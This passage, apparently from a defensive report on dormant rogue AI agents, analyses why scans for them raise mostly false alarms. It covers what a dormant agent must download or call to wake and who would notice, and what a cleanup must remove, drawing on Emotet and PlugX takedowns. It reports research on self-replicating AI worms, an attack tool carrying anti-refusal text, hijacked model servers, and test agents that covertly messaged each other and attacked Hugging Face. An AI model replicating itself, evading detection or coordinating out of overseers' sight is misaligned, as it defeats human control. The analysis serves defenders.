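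Self-hosted models are even harder to count, because outsiders can't see a model that runs privately on a home computer. Censys found 267,915 internet addresses with exposed AI software in July 2026, but 113,926 of them ran n8n, a tool for automating workflows that doesn't need a local model.

### Inactive agents are normal in companies

A long period without activity may not reliably indicate an unwanted dormant agent, because most company agents in one large sample were inactive too. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports figures from Arrakis Security, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks in 2026. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days. 19% had keys in their configuration that never expire.

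Arrakis is a security vendor and studied its own customers, so the percentages may not hold for other companies, let alone for home computers. The inactive agents in its study also weren't all dormant in the sense of having no scaffold running. A web request from outside the company could still start about a quarter of them, so some software was listening for requests.

Some of the agents ran only monthly or quarterly. An agent that runs every 91 days, as planned, will have been inactive for more than 60 days about a third of the time. The choir's agent would also be inactive for more than 60 days every summer.

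Many other agents appear to have been forgotten. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, says nobody removes unused agents because in most companies nobody owns them. Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026) reports that a second vendor, Token Security, found that 65% of the agentic chatbots it studied had never been used but still held working credentials. A scan for inactive agents with working credentials would therefore mostly find neglected office software.

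### A scan of 10 million machines

The base rate is the share of scanned machines or files that contain what the scan is meant to detect. Suppose that 100 of 10 million machines hold a particular unwanted agent, a base rate of 1 in 100,000, and that the scan catches 90% of these machines and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Machines | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With the unwanted agent | 100 | 90 |
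| Without it | 9,999,900 | About 10,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | About 10,090 |

Only 90 of the 10,090 alarms are right, or 0.9%. In general,

share of alarms that are right = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

where b is the base rate, s is the share of unwanted agents that the scan catches, and f is the share of other machines that it wrongly flags. Catching more of the agents hardly helps. Even if the scan found all 100, only 1% of its alarms would be right.

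The false-alarm rate matters much more. For half the alarms to be right, the scan could wrongly flag only 90 of the 9,999,900 other machines, or about 9 in a million, which is 111 times lower than the assumed rate of 0.1%.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% across all machines means that the scan wrongly flags 10% of lawful agents, if 1% of the machines, or 100,000, hold such an agent and all the false alarms come from them. Xiong and Zhang compared the results of the three scanners used on ClawHub with the judgement of two experienced reviewers, and their findings suggest that 10% is a reasonable assumption.

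| Scanner | Skills of concern that it flagged | Other skills that it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 19% |
| Static analysis (automated inspection without running the skill) | 22% | 5% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 15% |

These rates apply to a pool of only 276 skills. The reviewers also counted anything that a person ought to check as a concern, so the table doesn't measure how well the scanners detect malicious skills. But the gap is still large. For half of its alarms to be right, the scan in the example could flag only 90 of the 100,000 lawful agents, or 0.09%.

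If a scanner wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files, and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm on about 39% of harmless machines with 500 text files each. A vendor's error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the vendor states whether it is per file or per machine.

The 100 infected machines are invented. The true number could be zero, in which case every alarm would be false.

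### What improves the odds

A sample from a real incident helps most when it contains a long passage of distinctive text. Only 3.4% of the instruction sets that Zarzycki collected shared a paragraph word for word with sets from at least two other owners, and about half of these also contained text from a generator or other tool. If an examiner first removes such standard text, a match on a long passage is good evidence that two files have a common origin. A match doesn't prove that the machine's owner is involved, since a security researcher might have saved a copy of the sample.

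A scan that catches fewer agents can still be more useful if it raises far fewer false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 10 million machines hold an agent. If a rule based on the sample misses half the agents because they have reworded the text, and wrongly flags one machine in a million, it would produce 50 true alarms and 10 false ones.

Investigators can also scan fewer machines. Suppose a seized server's records list 1,000 computers that connected to it, and 50 hold the agent. The original scan would find 45 of them and raise about one false alarm. It would miss the other 50 agents, on machines that never contacted the server. The false-alarm rate could also be much higher among the listed computers, for example if most belong to developers who have their own agents.

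| Scan | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scan of 10 million machines | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Same machines, rule from a known sample | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| 1,000 connected machines | 45 | 1 | 98% |
| 1,000 connected machines, 10% false-alarm rate | 45 | 95 | 32% |

Combining several signs can help too, as long as they are independent. Before the scan, the odds that a given machine holds the agent are 1 to 99,999. An alarm is 900 times as likely on a machine with the agent as on one without it (90% divided by 0.1%), so an alarm raises the odds to about 1 to 111. To reach even odds, the investigator needs further evidence that is 111 times as common on machines with the agent as on harmless machines that the scan flagged.

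Inactivity does little to distinguish unwanted agents from lawful ones. Even if every unwanted agent had been inactive for 180 days, judging by Arrakis's figures, 44% of lawful company agents would have been too, so inactivity improves the odds that an alarm is correct by a factor of at most 2.3. An embedded key that never expires improves them by a factor of at most 5.3. If the two signs were independent, together they would raise the share of correct alarms from 0.9% to about 10%. The real gain is probably smaller, because not every unwanted agent would have both signs, and neglected agents may be more likely to have old keys.

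Checking the same files with more scanners can raise more alarms. Of the 61,990 skills that all three of ClawHub's scanners checked, 24,148 received a flag from at least one scanner, but only 446 received one from all three. Acting only when all three agree would eliminate 98% of these alarms, but it would also miss most skills of concern, since the static scanner caught only 22% of them in Xiong and Zhang's test.

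When an agent's files are ambiguous, evidence of its activity can help. Shadowserver Foundation's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) counted about 4,200 exposed installations of AI attack tools on 23 November 2026. Some may belong to security teams that test systems with permission. Over two weeks that month, Shadowserver's honeypots, decoy systems set up to attract attackers, received traffic from more than 80 addresses running such tools. This traffic is much stronger evidence of an attack than the software alone, but a dormant agent does not produce any.

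### The cost of checking alarms

If a reviewer needs 30 minutes for each alarm, reviewing the original scan's alarms would take about 5,045 hours, or roughly three years for one person. At an assumed $60 an hour, this would cost about $303,000, or $3,400 for each agent found, which a large company or a government could afford once.

But reviewers would have to repeat this work with every new scan unless they keep a list of files they have cleared. A list of hashes would need constant updating because owners edit their agents' instructions. Zarzycki found that 82% of instruction sets had changed since their creation.

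Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the 10,000 false alarms, they will report 100 harmless machines, more than the 90 that hold the agent. In many cases the reviewer won't be able to tell from the files alone and will have to ask the owner, which takes longer than half an hour.

### Permission to search

Censys and Shadowserver can count exposed software without asking each owner because they examine what is visible to anyone on the internet. Reading a computer's private files requires access to its disk, and unauthorised access to a computer can be a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK Computer Misuse Act. Neither law has a general exception for people searching for malware.

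In the United States, the Fourth Amendment generally requires the police to get a warrant, based on probable cause, before they search someone's computer. Courts have not set a percentage for probable cause, but an alarm with a 0.9% chance of being right would be weak grounds by itself. A match with a known sample or a connection to a seized server would be much stronger grounds.

Companies have more freedom to scan their own equipment, and cloud providers may scan customers' files where their contracts and the law allow it. In the European Union, both still need a legal basis to process personal data and may process only what is necessary for their purpose. One person's consent may not be enough, since an agent's memory files can contain information about many other people, such as the singers' reasons for missing rehearsals.

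In the original example, reviewers would open private files on about 10,000 harmless machines to find 90 unwanted agents. An organisation can reduce this intrusion by running the scan on each machine and sending the reviewer only the passage that caused the alarm. The reviewer can ask the owner about that passage before requesting other files.

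## What must the agent fetch or use when it wakes, and who can see it?

A dormant agent does nothing that could draw attention to it, but waking it takes activity that other people may notice. An agent that saved 119 GB of disk space by not keeping its model still needs one to produce a reply. It has to download public weights, use a model already on the machine, or call an endpoint where one is running.

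Each route leaves different traces, and different people hold them. In the table below, the network operator is whoever runs the connection, such as a company's IT department or a household's internet provider. The cloud host is the company that owns the machine, if the agent runs on a rented one. The entries are inferences from how the software works, not observations of a real case.

| Who might notice | Downloading public weights | Using a model already on the machine | Calling an endpoint elsewhere |
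|---|---|---|---|
| Machine owner | Less free disk space, then heavy use of memory and processors | Heavy use of memory and processors | A small running program |
| Network operator | Gigabytes arriving from a model hub | Nothing from the model itself | Repeated small requests to the same address |
| Model hub | The files requested, the time and the network address | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cloud host | A large transfer, then heavy computing | Heavy computing | A cheap server with light traffic |
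| Endpoint owner | Not involved | Not involved | The full text of every request |

### Downloading public weights

The shortest possible download time depends only on the size of the files and the speed of the connection:

t = 8S / B

S is the size in bytes, B is the speed in bits per second, and the 8 converts bytes to bits. The 119 GB model from Palisade's experiments is 952 billion bits, so transferring it at 1 gigabit per second takes 952 seconds, or about 16 minutes.

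| What the agent fetches | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own text files | 50 KB | 0.0004 seconds | 0.004 seconds |
| A typical adapter | 34 MB | 0.3 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| A model with 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 2 minutes | 21 minutes |
| The model in Palisade's experiments | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| A model with 500 billion parameters | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |

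Real downloads take longer if the hub or the local network is slow, but someone with a good connection could still fetch most of these models in an afternoon, so the download is not much of an obstacle. It does show up in traffic records. If an office computer normally receives 2 GB a day, a 119 GB download is about two months' traffic at once. For a developer who tries new models every week, the same download would be routine.

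Hubs encrypt their connections, so a network operator can usually see which site a computer contacted and how much data arrived, but not which files it downloaded. The operator may still be able to guess the model by comparing the total with the file sizes that hubs publish.

A model hub can record each file it sends, along with the time, the network address and, if the user has signed in, the account name. It is unclear how long hubs keep these records. For a popular model, the records alone would also be of little use in spotting an agent, since one more download of Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, would look like millions of others.

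The hub's download records become more useful once an investigator has found a stored package, because the package's configuration names the model. With legal authority, the investigator could then ask the hub who downloaded that model during a particular week. The answer might identify the machine if only a dozen people have ever downloaded the model, but is less likely to if the model is popular.

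The agent may also need to fetch its scaffold. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay about agents that copy themselves, gives a harmless example. Alice tells her OpenClaw agent to copy itself to a server at the cloud company DigitalOcean. While she sleeps, the agent uses her login to create the server, downloads OpenClaw from its public repository, copies over its persona and other personal files, and starts the new instance. Alice can see the new server on her bill, DigitalOcean knows when her account created it, and the site hosting OpenClaw's code could log the download. Developers routinely create servers and download public code, so these records would look suspicious only if Alice knew she hadn't asked for a server.

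### Waking on cheap hardware

After the download, the agent still has to get the model running. On weak hardware this could take far longer than the download, according to an Anthropic study published on 12 October 2026. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) investigated whether small models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as TV boxes and smart ovens. They note that an AI worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, could either carry its weights or download them again from a public hub.

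The researchers ran the open-weight model Gemma4-26B-A4B across 15 connected off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. Together the boxes generated 0.39 tokens per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. At that speed, a 20-token confirmation to one of the choir's tenors would take 51 seconds.

The researchers estimated how long a model would take to get inference running on a new device, based on the speed of the boxes and the number of tokens models had needed in separate setup tests. They estimated 28–51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71–150 hours for the larger Gemma model. A 9-billion-parameter model compressed to half a byte per parameter takes up 4.5 GB and downloads in six minutes at 100 Mbit/s. The owner of a TV box would probably not notice the download, but might notice the box running slowly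 during setup.

These estimates don't apply directly to a dormant agent because they assume that a model is already running somewhere and working out, token by token, how to set up an unfamiliar device. A dormant agent has no running model, so it needs a prepared startup script or a person to start it. On a computer that already has the right inference software, a script could do this in minutes. The 28–51 hours are a better guide to how long an agent would take to move to unfamiliar hardware than to how long it would take to restart on a computer already set up for it.

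The experiments also did not show a small model copying itself from start to finish. Qwen3.5-9B got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware, including Macs, servers and a gaming PC. The researchers tested spread between machines separately, on eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud that had been left open on purpose. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. It was far too large to run on the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device it reached. No other open-weight model tested could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it.

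Zhou and Freeman expect this gap to close. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, those with up to 30 billion parameters would match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the study, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the scenario was reasonable to consider but cautioned against treating it as a prediction.

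Even a model that could manage the whole process would gain little computing power from such devices. Anthropic considered a network of two million, about the size of the Kimwolf botnet (a large group of hijacked devices) at its peak. At 15 devices per copy, the network could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma, but their combined output would only match that of about 40 H100 data-centre GPUs. Tom's Hardware calculates that setting up two million devices at 28 hours each would take about 6,300 years of agent time, though many agents could share the work. An agent that wakes on a TV box would therefore be of little use to anyone unless it could reach a better computer.

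### Using a model already on the machine

The agent doesn't need to download a model if the machine already has a suitable one. The security company Dreadnode built prototype malware that works this way, using the models and inference software it finds on the host. In his newsletter Import AI (2025), Jack Clark described the project and argued that language models are so large and need so much computing power that self-spreading AI malware would have to be a parasite on other people's machines. He hoped such prototypes would push people to keep the AI systems on their devices out of reach of other programs.

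With this route, the model hub and the network operator see nothing of the model. Only the machine's owner (and the cloud host, if there is one) can notice it starting up. An uncompressed 8-billion-parameter model occupies at least 16 GB of memory and can keep a graphics processor busy for as long as the agent is working. Some inference programs also keep records. Murtuza found that LM Studio logs requests from other software, so the owner may be able to read the agent's requests.

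An owner who runs a local model every day has no reason to be surprised by a busy graphics processor, so they may not look into it. Activity while the owner is asleep may be a better clue, although a lawful agent running scheduled tasks could also cause it.

This route also depends on which models the owner has kept. When the choir's secretary deleted her weights in July, an unwanted agent on the same disk would have lost its model too. Another model might still be there, but a small one might not be able to follow the agent's instructions.

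### Calling an endpoint

An agent that calls an endpoint needs neither the weights nor a powerful computer, and its requests are small. If it sends 50 KB of instructions and notes every half hour, that is 2.4 MB a day. At that rate, it would take about 136 years to match the data transferred in one download of the 119 GB model.

But those 50 KB are the private part of the agent, and the endpoint must read them. Encryption can hide the text from the network operator but not from the endpoint owner. These few pages are hard to pick out from a computer's other documents in a storage scan, but they reach the endpoint already identified as a prompt.

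The endpoint owner may be a company that sells access to its models, the person who controls the agent, or a stranger whose server the agent is using without permission. A controller who runs the endpoint is unlikely to report the agent. A stranger has more reason to report it, but must first discover that it is using the server.

#### The Toronto worm

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, shows how a few machines with a model can serve many without one. In this project, led by the University of Toronto and made public in June 2026, the researchers built an experimental worm that runs on an open-weight model small enough for a single GPU. When the worm took over a machine with a suitable GPU, it installed a copy of the model there. Weaker machines, such as internet-connected household devices, received only the agent software and sent their queries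 to an infected GPU machine.

The team ran 15 seven-day experiments on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses. On average, the worm copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. It never called a commercial model service, so no company could have monitored its requests or cut it off.

A device can therefore store an agent even if it could never run a model. Such a copy still depends on a GPU machine elsewhere. If the device were switched off for three months, the GPU machine might be cleaned or replaced in the meantime, and the agent would have nothing to query when it woke. This is an inference, because the experiments tested active spread, not dormancy.

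The owners of the GPU machines could notice the load, and a network operator could notice household devices regularly querying a workstation. The researchers deliberately left out features that would conceal the worm or reduce its traffic. The experiments therefore show that the architecture works, but not how visible a criminal's version would be.

#### The "Skynet" agent

In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec captured the instructions of a real attack tool. The people who built it named its most autonomous mode "Skynet". The tool searched the internet for AI models that their owners had left open to anyone, then used them to plan attacks. Its own software carried out the attacks on other victims, while the models' owners paid for the computing, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

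The tool contacted a honeypot that Symantec had disguised as an unprotected AI service. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) reports that the operators sent it their entire working prompt, believing a live model would carry it out. Without examining any of the attackers' disks, Symantec learned that the request described about 74 tools, authorised up to 100,000 steps without human approval and included text meant to stop a commercial model from refusing.

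If an agent used one endpoint for all 100,000 steps and sent 50 KB at each step, it would transfer 5 GB in total. Many people download more than that in an evening of watching films, but the endpoint's owner could read all 100,000 requests.

The case is limited as evidence because the honeypot did not run the tools, so Symantec saw what the agent was supposed to do but not what it achieved. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec did not say how many attackers there were or how many break-ins succeeded. There is also no sign that the agent had ever been dormant.

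Other decoys, run by Amazon, have collected similar material. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* describes how agents that were stealing API keys between October and mid-November 2026 revealed their instructions, attack plans and reported findings to these servers. Amazon could not verify every result in these records, and an agent's report that it stole a key may be wrong.

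#### Open endpoints and their owners

Many real servers are as open as the decoys. SentinelLabs and Censys found 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama in 130 countries in early 2026, according to Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026). About half could carry out automated actions as well as generate text. The security company Zenity Labs saw three separate operators take over exposed AI servers between March and May. One sent a 140,000-character message, nearly three times the 50 KB estimate for an agent's own text, to load an attack framework.

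A dormant agent could store the address of such a server in a few dozen bytes. But the address may be useless months later if the owner has added a password or switched the server off, and searching for another attracts attention. The security company GreyNoise recorded more than 91,000 attack sessions against its decoy AI systems between October 2025 and January 2026. In one of two campaigns, two network addresses sent tens of thousands of requests asking trivial questions, such as how many states the US has, to find out which models were answering. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* says the questions were meant to avoid triggering alarms, but the number of requests made the campaign easy for GreyNoise to see.

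Ordinary owners are less likely to notice than GreyNoise or Symantec. Someone who left a server open by accident probably isn't reading its logs either, and may have configured it to keep none. The first sign of trouble could be a slow machine or an unexpectedly high bill.

### Would anyone notice hundreds of gigabytes?

Sceptics argue that language models are too large to spread unnoticed. Security experts told Live Science (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*) that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. Futurism reports that Jamieson O'Reilly made the same objection to Palisade's experiments, comparing such a transfer to walking through a china shop while swinging a ball and chain.

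The objection is strong when an agent copies weights from one machine to another, as most successful agents did in the tests by Palisade Research. Two office computers rarely have a good reason to exchange 119 GB, and twenty copies come to 2.4 TB, which would fill a 1 Gbit/s connection for more than five hours. Anthropic's researchers largely agree. According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, they expect defenders to see multi-gigabyte files arriving on newly infected devices and unusual traffic between machines that don't normally communicate. A worm could spread more slowly to be less conspicuous, but that would give defenders more time to find it.

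An architecture like the Toronto worm's weakens the objection without removing it. If a worm infected 20 machines and put a 20 GB model on only three of them, it would move 60 GB of weights instead of 400 GB. A company that monitors its internal traffic could still notice 60 GB, but most households don't monitor theirs.

An ordinary download from a public hub is hard to recognise as a problem because it comes from a well-known site and people download video games of a similar size. A dormant agent also needs only one download when it wakes, whereas a worm that carries its weights has to send them to each new machine that will run the model. How suspicious the download looks depends mainly on the device. A network operator has good reason to question a security camera contacting a model hub, but would learn little from the same connection on a programmer's laptop. A company that keeps a list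 of the machines its staff use to run models could check such downloads against that list.

If the model is already on the machine, there is no transfer to notice. The machine still needs enough memory and computing power to run it, which is the other half of the sceptics' case. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that a system as powerful as Claude Mythos could not currently replicate itself because of the resources it requires. That is a good argument against the largest models, but a weaker one against the single-GPU model in the Toronto experiments.

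An agent that calls an endpoint doesn't move the weights, so the objection from their size no longer applies. The text of its calls can still be evidence, but its value depends on who receives it. A commercial provider handles requests from huge numbers of lawful agents, many of them with OpenClaw's standard instructions, so it faces the same base-rate problem as someone scanning disks. A decoy server has no lawful customers, though some of the requests it receives may still be harmless. Most of the 127,000 outside requests to Symantec's honeypot were attempts to find models, try stolen keys or read configuration files, and some may have come from researchers counting exposed servers. A complete set of attack instructions is much harder to explain innocently. But a decoy can detect only the agents that contact it, and an agent that wakes with a valid key to a paid account doesn't need to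 look for open servers.

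## What would a cleanup have to remove or disable?

Suppose the choir's secretary discovers in October that an intruder copied her agent's folder from the desktop in July. The copies may be on computers she doesn't know about, and some may be running under the intruder's instructions. Deleting the files on her own desktop doesn't affect them, but she doesn't need to find the copies to cancel the calendar token they all contain.

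### Three aims

A cleanup can try to delete every copy of an agent, prevent any copy from waking, or make a copy harmless if it does wake. Deletion is the hardest because it succeeds only if someone finds every copy, including those in backups. Removing any one of a copy's model, software, hardware or whatever starts it prevents the copy from waking, as long as it can't get a replacement. A woken copy does little harm if it has no working accounts, no money and no way into other machines.

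Deleting public weights achieves none of these aims reliably. The agent's own files stay where they are, and its keys still work. A copy can still wake, because popular models have mirrors and the agent could use another model or an endpoint. Lawful users would lose access to the model's official source. Deleting the weights from one machine only delays the agent until it downloads them again.

| Measure | Deletes copies? | Prevents waking? | Makes a woken copy harmless? |
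|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the agent's files | Only those found | Only for those copies | No |
| Deleting public weights | No | Rarely | No |
| Revoking credentials | No | If the copy needs them to reach a model or server | For the accounts concerned |
| Closing hosting accounts | Those on the closed servers | For those copies | No |
| Closing endpoint accounts | No | Until the copy finds another model | No |
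| Cutting off funds | No | Eventually, if the copy has to pay for hardware or a model | Partly |
| Repairing the entry point | No | No | Stops it spreading by that route |

### The arithmetic of deletion

If a search finds each of n copies with probability d, independently of the others, then

P(all found) = dⁿ

average number of survivors = n(1 − d)

A cleanup with a 99% chance of finding each of 100 copies has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding them all, and on average it misses one.

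| Chance of finding each copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The table gives the chance of finding every copy. To have a 95% chance of finding all 100, the search would need a 99.95% chance of finding each one.

If a second search also finds 99% of copies, and its misses are independent of the first search's, only one copy in 10,000 escapes both. The chance of finding all 100 then rises to 99%.

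Repeated searches tend to miss the same copies for the same reasons. Suppose each search finds and deletes 99% of the copies on computers that are switched on, but five of the 100 copies are on USB drives in desk drawers. The first search leaves about six copies, and the second and all later searches leave the same five. The team might still measure a 99% success rate if it tested the search only on running computers.

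A shared weakness can also make the outcome all or nothing. If all 100 copies are identical, a pattern rule either matches every one or misses every one. If the chance of a match is 99%, the average number of survivors is still one, but the cleanup has a 99% chance of removing every copy and a 1% chance of removing none. A defender therefore can't judge from the average alone how likely a cleanup is to succeed.

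### How quickly one survivor can restore the population

If the number of copies doubles in every period T, then s survivors grow back to N copies after

t = T × log₂(N / s)

One survivor that doubles weekly reaches 100 copies after 6.6 weeks. Six survivors, as in the USB drive example, take about four weeks.

Repeated searches shrink the population only if they are frequent enough. A population that doubles weekly grows by a factor of 2^w between searches w weeks apart, and a search that finds a share d of the copies leaves 1 − d. If each search finds 99% of copies, searching every six weeks shrinks the population, multiplying it by 64 × 0.01 = 0.64 per round, while searching every seven weeks lets it grow by a factor of 1.28. This calculation again assumes that the searches don't all miss the same places.

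The weekly doubling rate is invented. The experimental Toronto worm spread faster, reaching about 20 machines in a week, but its makers had filled the test network with known weaknesses. Nobody has measured how fast a self-directed agent grows on the open internet.

No model is running to copy a dormant survivor, so it remains a single package until something starts it, perhaps long after the defenders have stopped searching.

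Deletion also gets harder the later it starts. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reviewed several cases from the summer of 2026 in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems or tried to deceive real people. Every case took at least several days to detect, and some took weeks or months. If one copy doubled every week, there would be 256 copies after eight weeks, and a search with a 99% chance of finding each copy would have less than an 8% chance of finding them all.

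### Backups, synchronised folders and old versions

Restoring a backup brings back deleted files, so it can also undo a cleanup. Suppose an office keeps each daily backup for 30 days and each monthly backup for a year. An agent that has been on a computer for 40 days is in all 30 daily backups and at least one monthly backup. If the computer's disk fails four months after the cleanup, the technician may restore that monthly backup and the agent with it.

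Small files are especially likely to return from backups. Thirty full copies of a 50 KB package take up 1.5 MB, which nobody would notice, while thirty copies of a 119 GB model would need 3.6 TB. Many backup programs store an unchanged file only once, but an owner short of space still has reason to exclude the model and not the package.

Deleting a file from a synchronised folder also deletes it from the other connected devices, but many synchronisation services keep deleted files recoverable for a few weeks. A laptop that was switched off during the cleanup still has the old files. When it reconnects, it may delete them or upload them again, depending on the software.

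If the choir's secretary backs up her workspace to an online repository, deleting the agent's instructions from the current version leaves them in the earlier versions. To remove them from the repository, she would have to delete it entirely or rewrite its history, and anyone who had already downloaded it would still have the old versions.

Restoring the workspace folder alone from a backup cannot start anything, but a full backup of the computer also contains the scaffold, the logins and the startup entry, so the agent could run again the next time the computer starts. A key that its issuer has revoked stays useless after the restoration, which is a good reason to revoke keys as well as delete files.

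An administrator can scan restored files before using them, preferably with pattern rules or similarity hashes, because the backup probably contains an earlier version of the agent's notes.

### When to rebuild the machine

Deleting the agent's files is reasonable if the examiner knows everything the agent could have changed. A choir's agent, for example, might have permission to edit only one folder and one calendar. But an agent that could run any command with administrator rights may have installed other programs, created accounts or changed settings. Different copies may also have made different changes, so even a thorough inspection of one machine doesn't show what happened on another.

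Rebuilding the machine is then safer than deleting only what the examiner found, because it also removes changes the examiner missed. This means saving a copy of the disk as evidence, erasing the disk, and reinstalling the operating system and programs from trusted sources. The owner can restore documents from a backup but should leave out programs and startup entries, and should replace every key that was on the machine.

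Rebuilding a machine takes hours and needs the owner's cooperation, so police who clean thousands of strangers' computers remotely cannot do it. They can only remove one known program, and two earlier operations against ordinary malware illustrate how well that works.

### Emotet

Emotet was a botnet that spread mainly through emails with malicious attachments or links. Its operators used the infected computers to install other criminals' malware. On 27 January 2021, Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) announced that authorities from eight countries had taken control of its infrastructure.

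According to the US Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, foreign police gained lawful access to Emotet servers abroad and replaced the malware on those in their own jurisdictions with a file they had made. Infected computers downloaded this file as a routine Emotet update, and it cut them off from Emotet's operators. Investigators had identified about 1.6 million infected computers worldwide between April 2020 and January 2021, more than 45,000 of them in the United States.

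The file also triggered an uninstall on 25 April that reached about one million computers, according to SecurityWeek. Measured by deletion, the operation was very successful.

Emotet returned in November. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) explains that another botnet, TrickBot, was installing new versions of Emotet on computers it already controlled. TrickBot had survived its own takedown, and Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point counted more than 140,000 TrickBot victims since that takedown.

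The Justice Department said at the time that the police file removed Emotet but not other malware that Emotet had already installed. Emotet had distributed TrickBot, so some computers may have received TrickBot from Emotet, lost Emotet in April and got Emotet back from TrickBot in November. Rebuilding those computers would have removed TrickBot too and prevented the reinfection.

The regrowth was slow at first. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022) found that the new control servers appeared in November, but the number of infected computers did not rise noticeably until mid-January. By March 2022, the researchers had counted about 130,000 infected computers in 179 countries, or 8% of the earlier 1.6 million, although the two counts cover periods of different lengths.

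Emotet returned because its operators still had the program and could write new versions, and because a partner gave them access to victims, not because the uninstall had missed a copy. Similarly, a person who kept an AI agent's 50 KB package could start again even if a cleanup found every copy on every infected machine.

### PlugX

The PlugX operation targeted malware whose operators had apparently abandoned one of its control servers. This version of PlugX, which US authorities attribute to hackers paid by the Chinese government, spreads through USB drives and starts automatically with Windows. Each copy contacts the same fixed network address for instructions. The French security company Sekoia took control of the server at that address in 2023. Its researchers then found that PlugX had a built-in self-delete command.

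The FBI needed a court's permission to send this command to computers in the United States. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* cites Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which lets a judge issue a single warrant for remote searches if criminals have damaged computers in five or more federal court districts. The FBI tested the command first and confirmed that it did not affect legitimate files. The warrant did not allow agents to collect the contents of the computers or change anything else on them.

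When an infected computer contacted the server, the server requested its network address and sent the command if the address was in the United States. The FBI obtained nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025, and the Justice Department reported in January 2025 that the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks. The FBI notified the owners through their internet providers.

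It is hard to tell what share of the infected computers this was. At least 45,000 US IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but one computer can use many addresses over a year, and a whole office can share one address. According to the affidavit for the ninth warrant, from December 2024, numerous US computers were still infected.

French police and Sekoia led the international operation against the PlugX malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries requested records of infected networks and 22 expressed interest in removing the malware, but only ten did so through Sekoia's system. They sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 addresses. Security Affairs reports about 2.5 million infections in more than 170 countries. Removing the malware was technically simple, but each country needed a legal basis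 for changing files on private computers.

Repeated searches for PlugX would also have kept missing some of the same copies. Only computers that were switched on and contacted the server could receive the cleanup command. Sekoia designed a second method that could also clean USB drives, but according to SecurityWeek, it would reach only drives connected to an infected computer at the time. The campaign mostly used the simpler command, which did not clean the drives. An infected drive that was unplugged during the cleanup could therefore reinfect a clean computer months later.

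### Where the comparison with malware fails

The PlugX operation worked because every active copy contacted the same address and ran the same command. A dormant agent doesn't contact any address, and its scaffold may have no command for remote deletion. Copies that have edited their own files may also differ from one another. The FBI could test its command on one version of PlugX and expect the same result elsewhere, but a test on one agent would less reliably predict the result on others.

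The legal position may differ too. Rule 41(b)(6)(B) covers computers damaged without authorisation. It could apply to an agent that broke into thousands of home computers, but it may not cover a copy on a rented server. Investigators would then probably have to approach the hosting company.

An agent is easier to stop in other respects. Unlike PlugX, which can run without outside help, an agent needs a model to do anything. If all the copies used the same endpoint, whoever controlled it could stop answering or send responses that led the scaffolds to shut down. This approach would resemble the PlugX operation. However, it is only an inference from how scaffolds work, and nobody appears to have tried it in a real cleanup. It would also reach only copies that were running.

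### Messages that outlasted the agents

Two incidents in 2026 show how many places a cleanup may have to search. In both, text remained after the agents that wrote it had stopped. The agents ran on OpenAI's closed models, on computers OpenAI provided, so neither incident is an example of a dormant open-weight agent.

In July, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through an internal store of software packages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), these agents left more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

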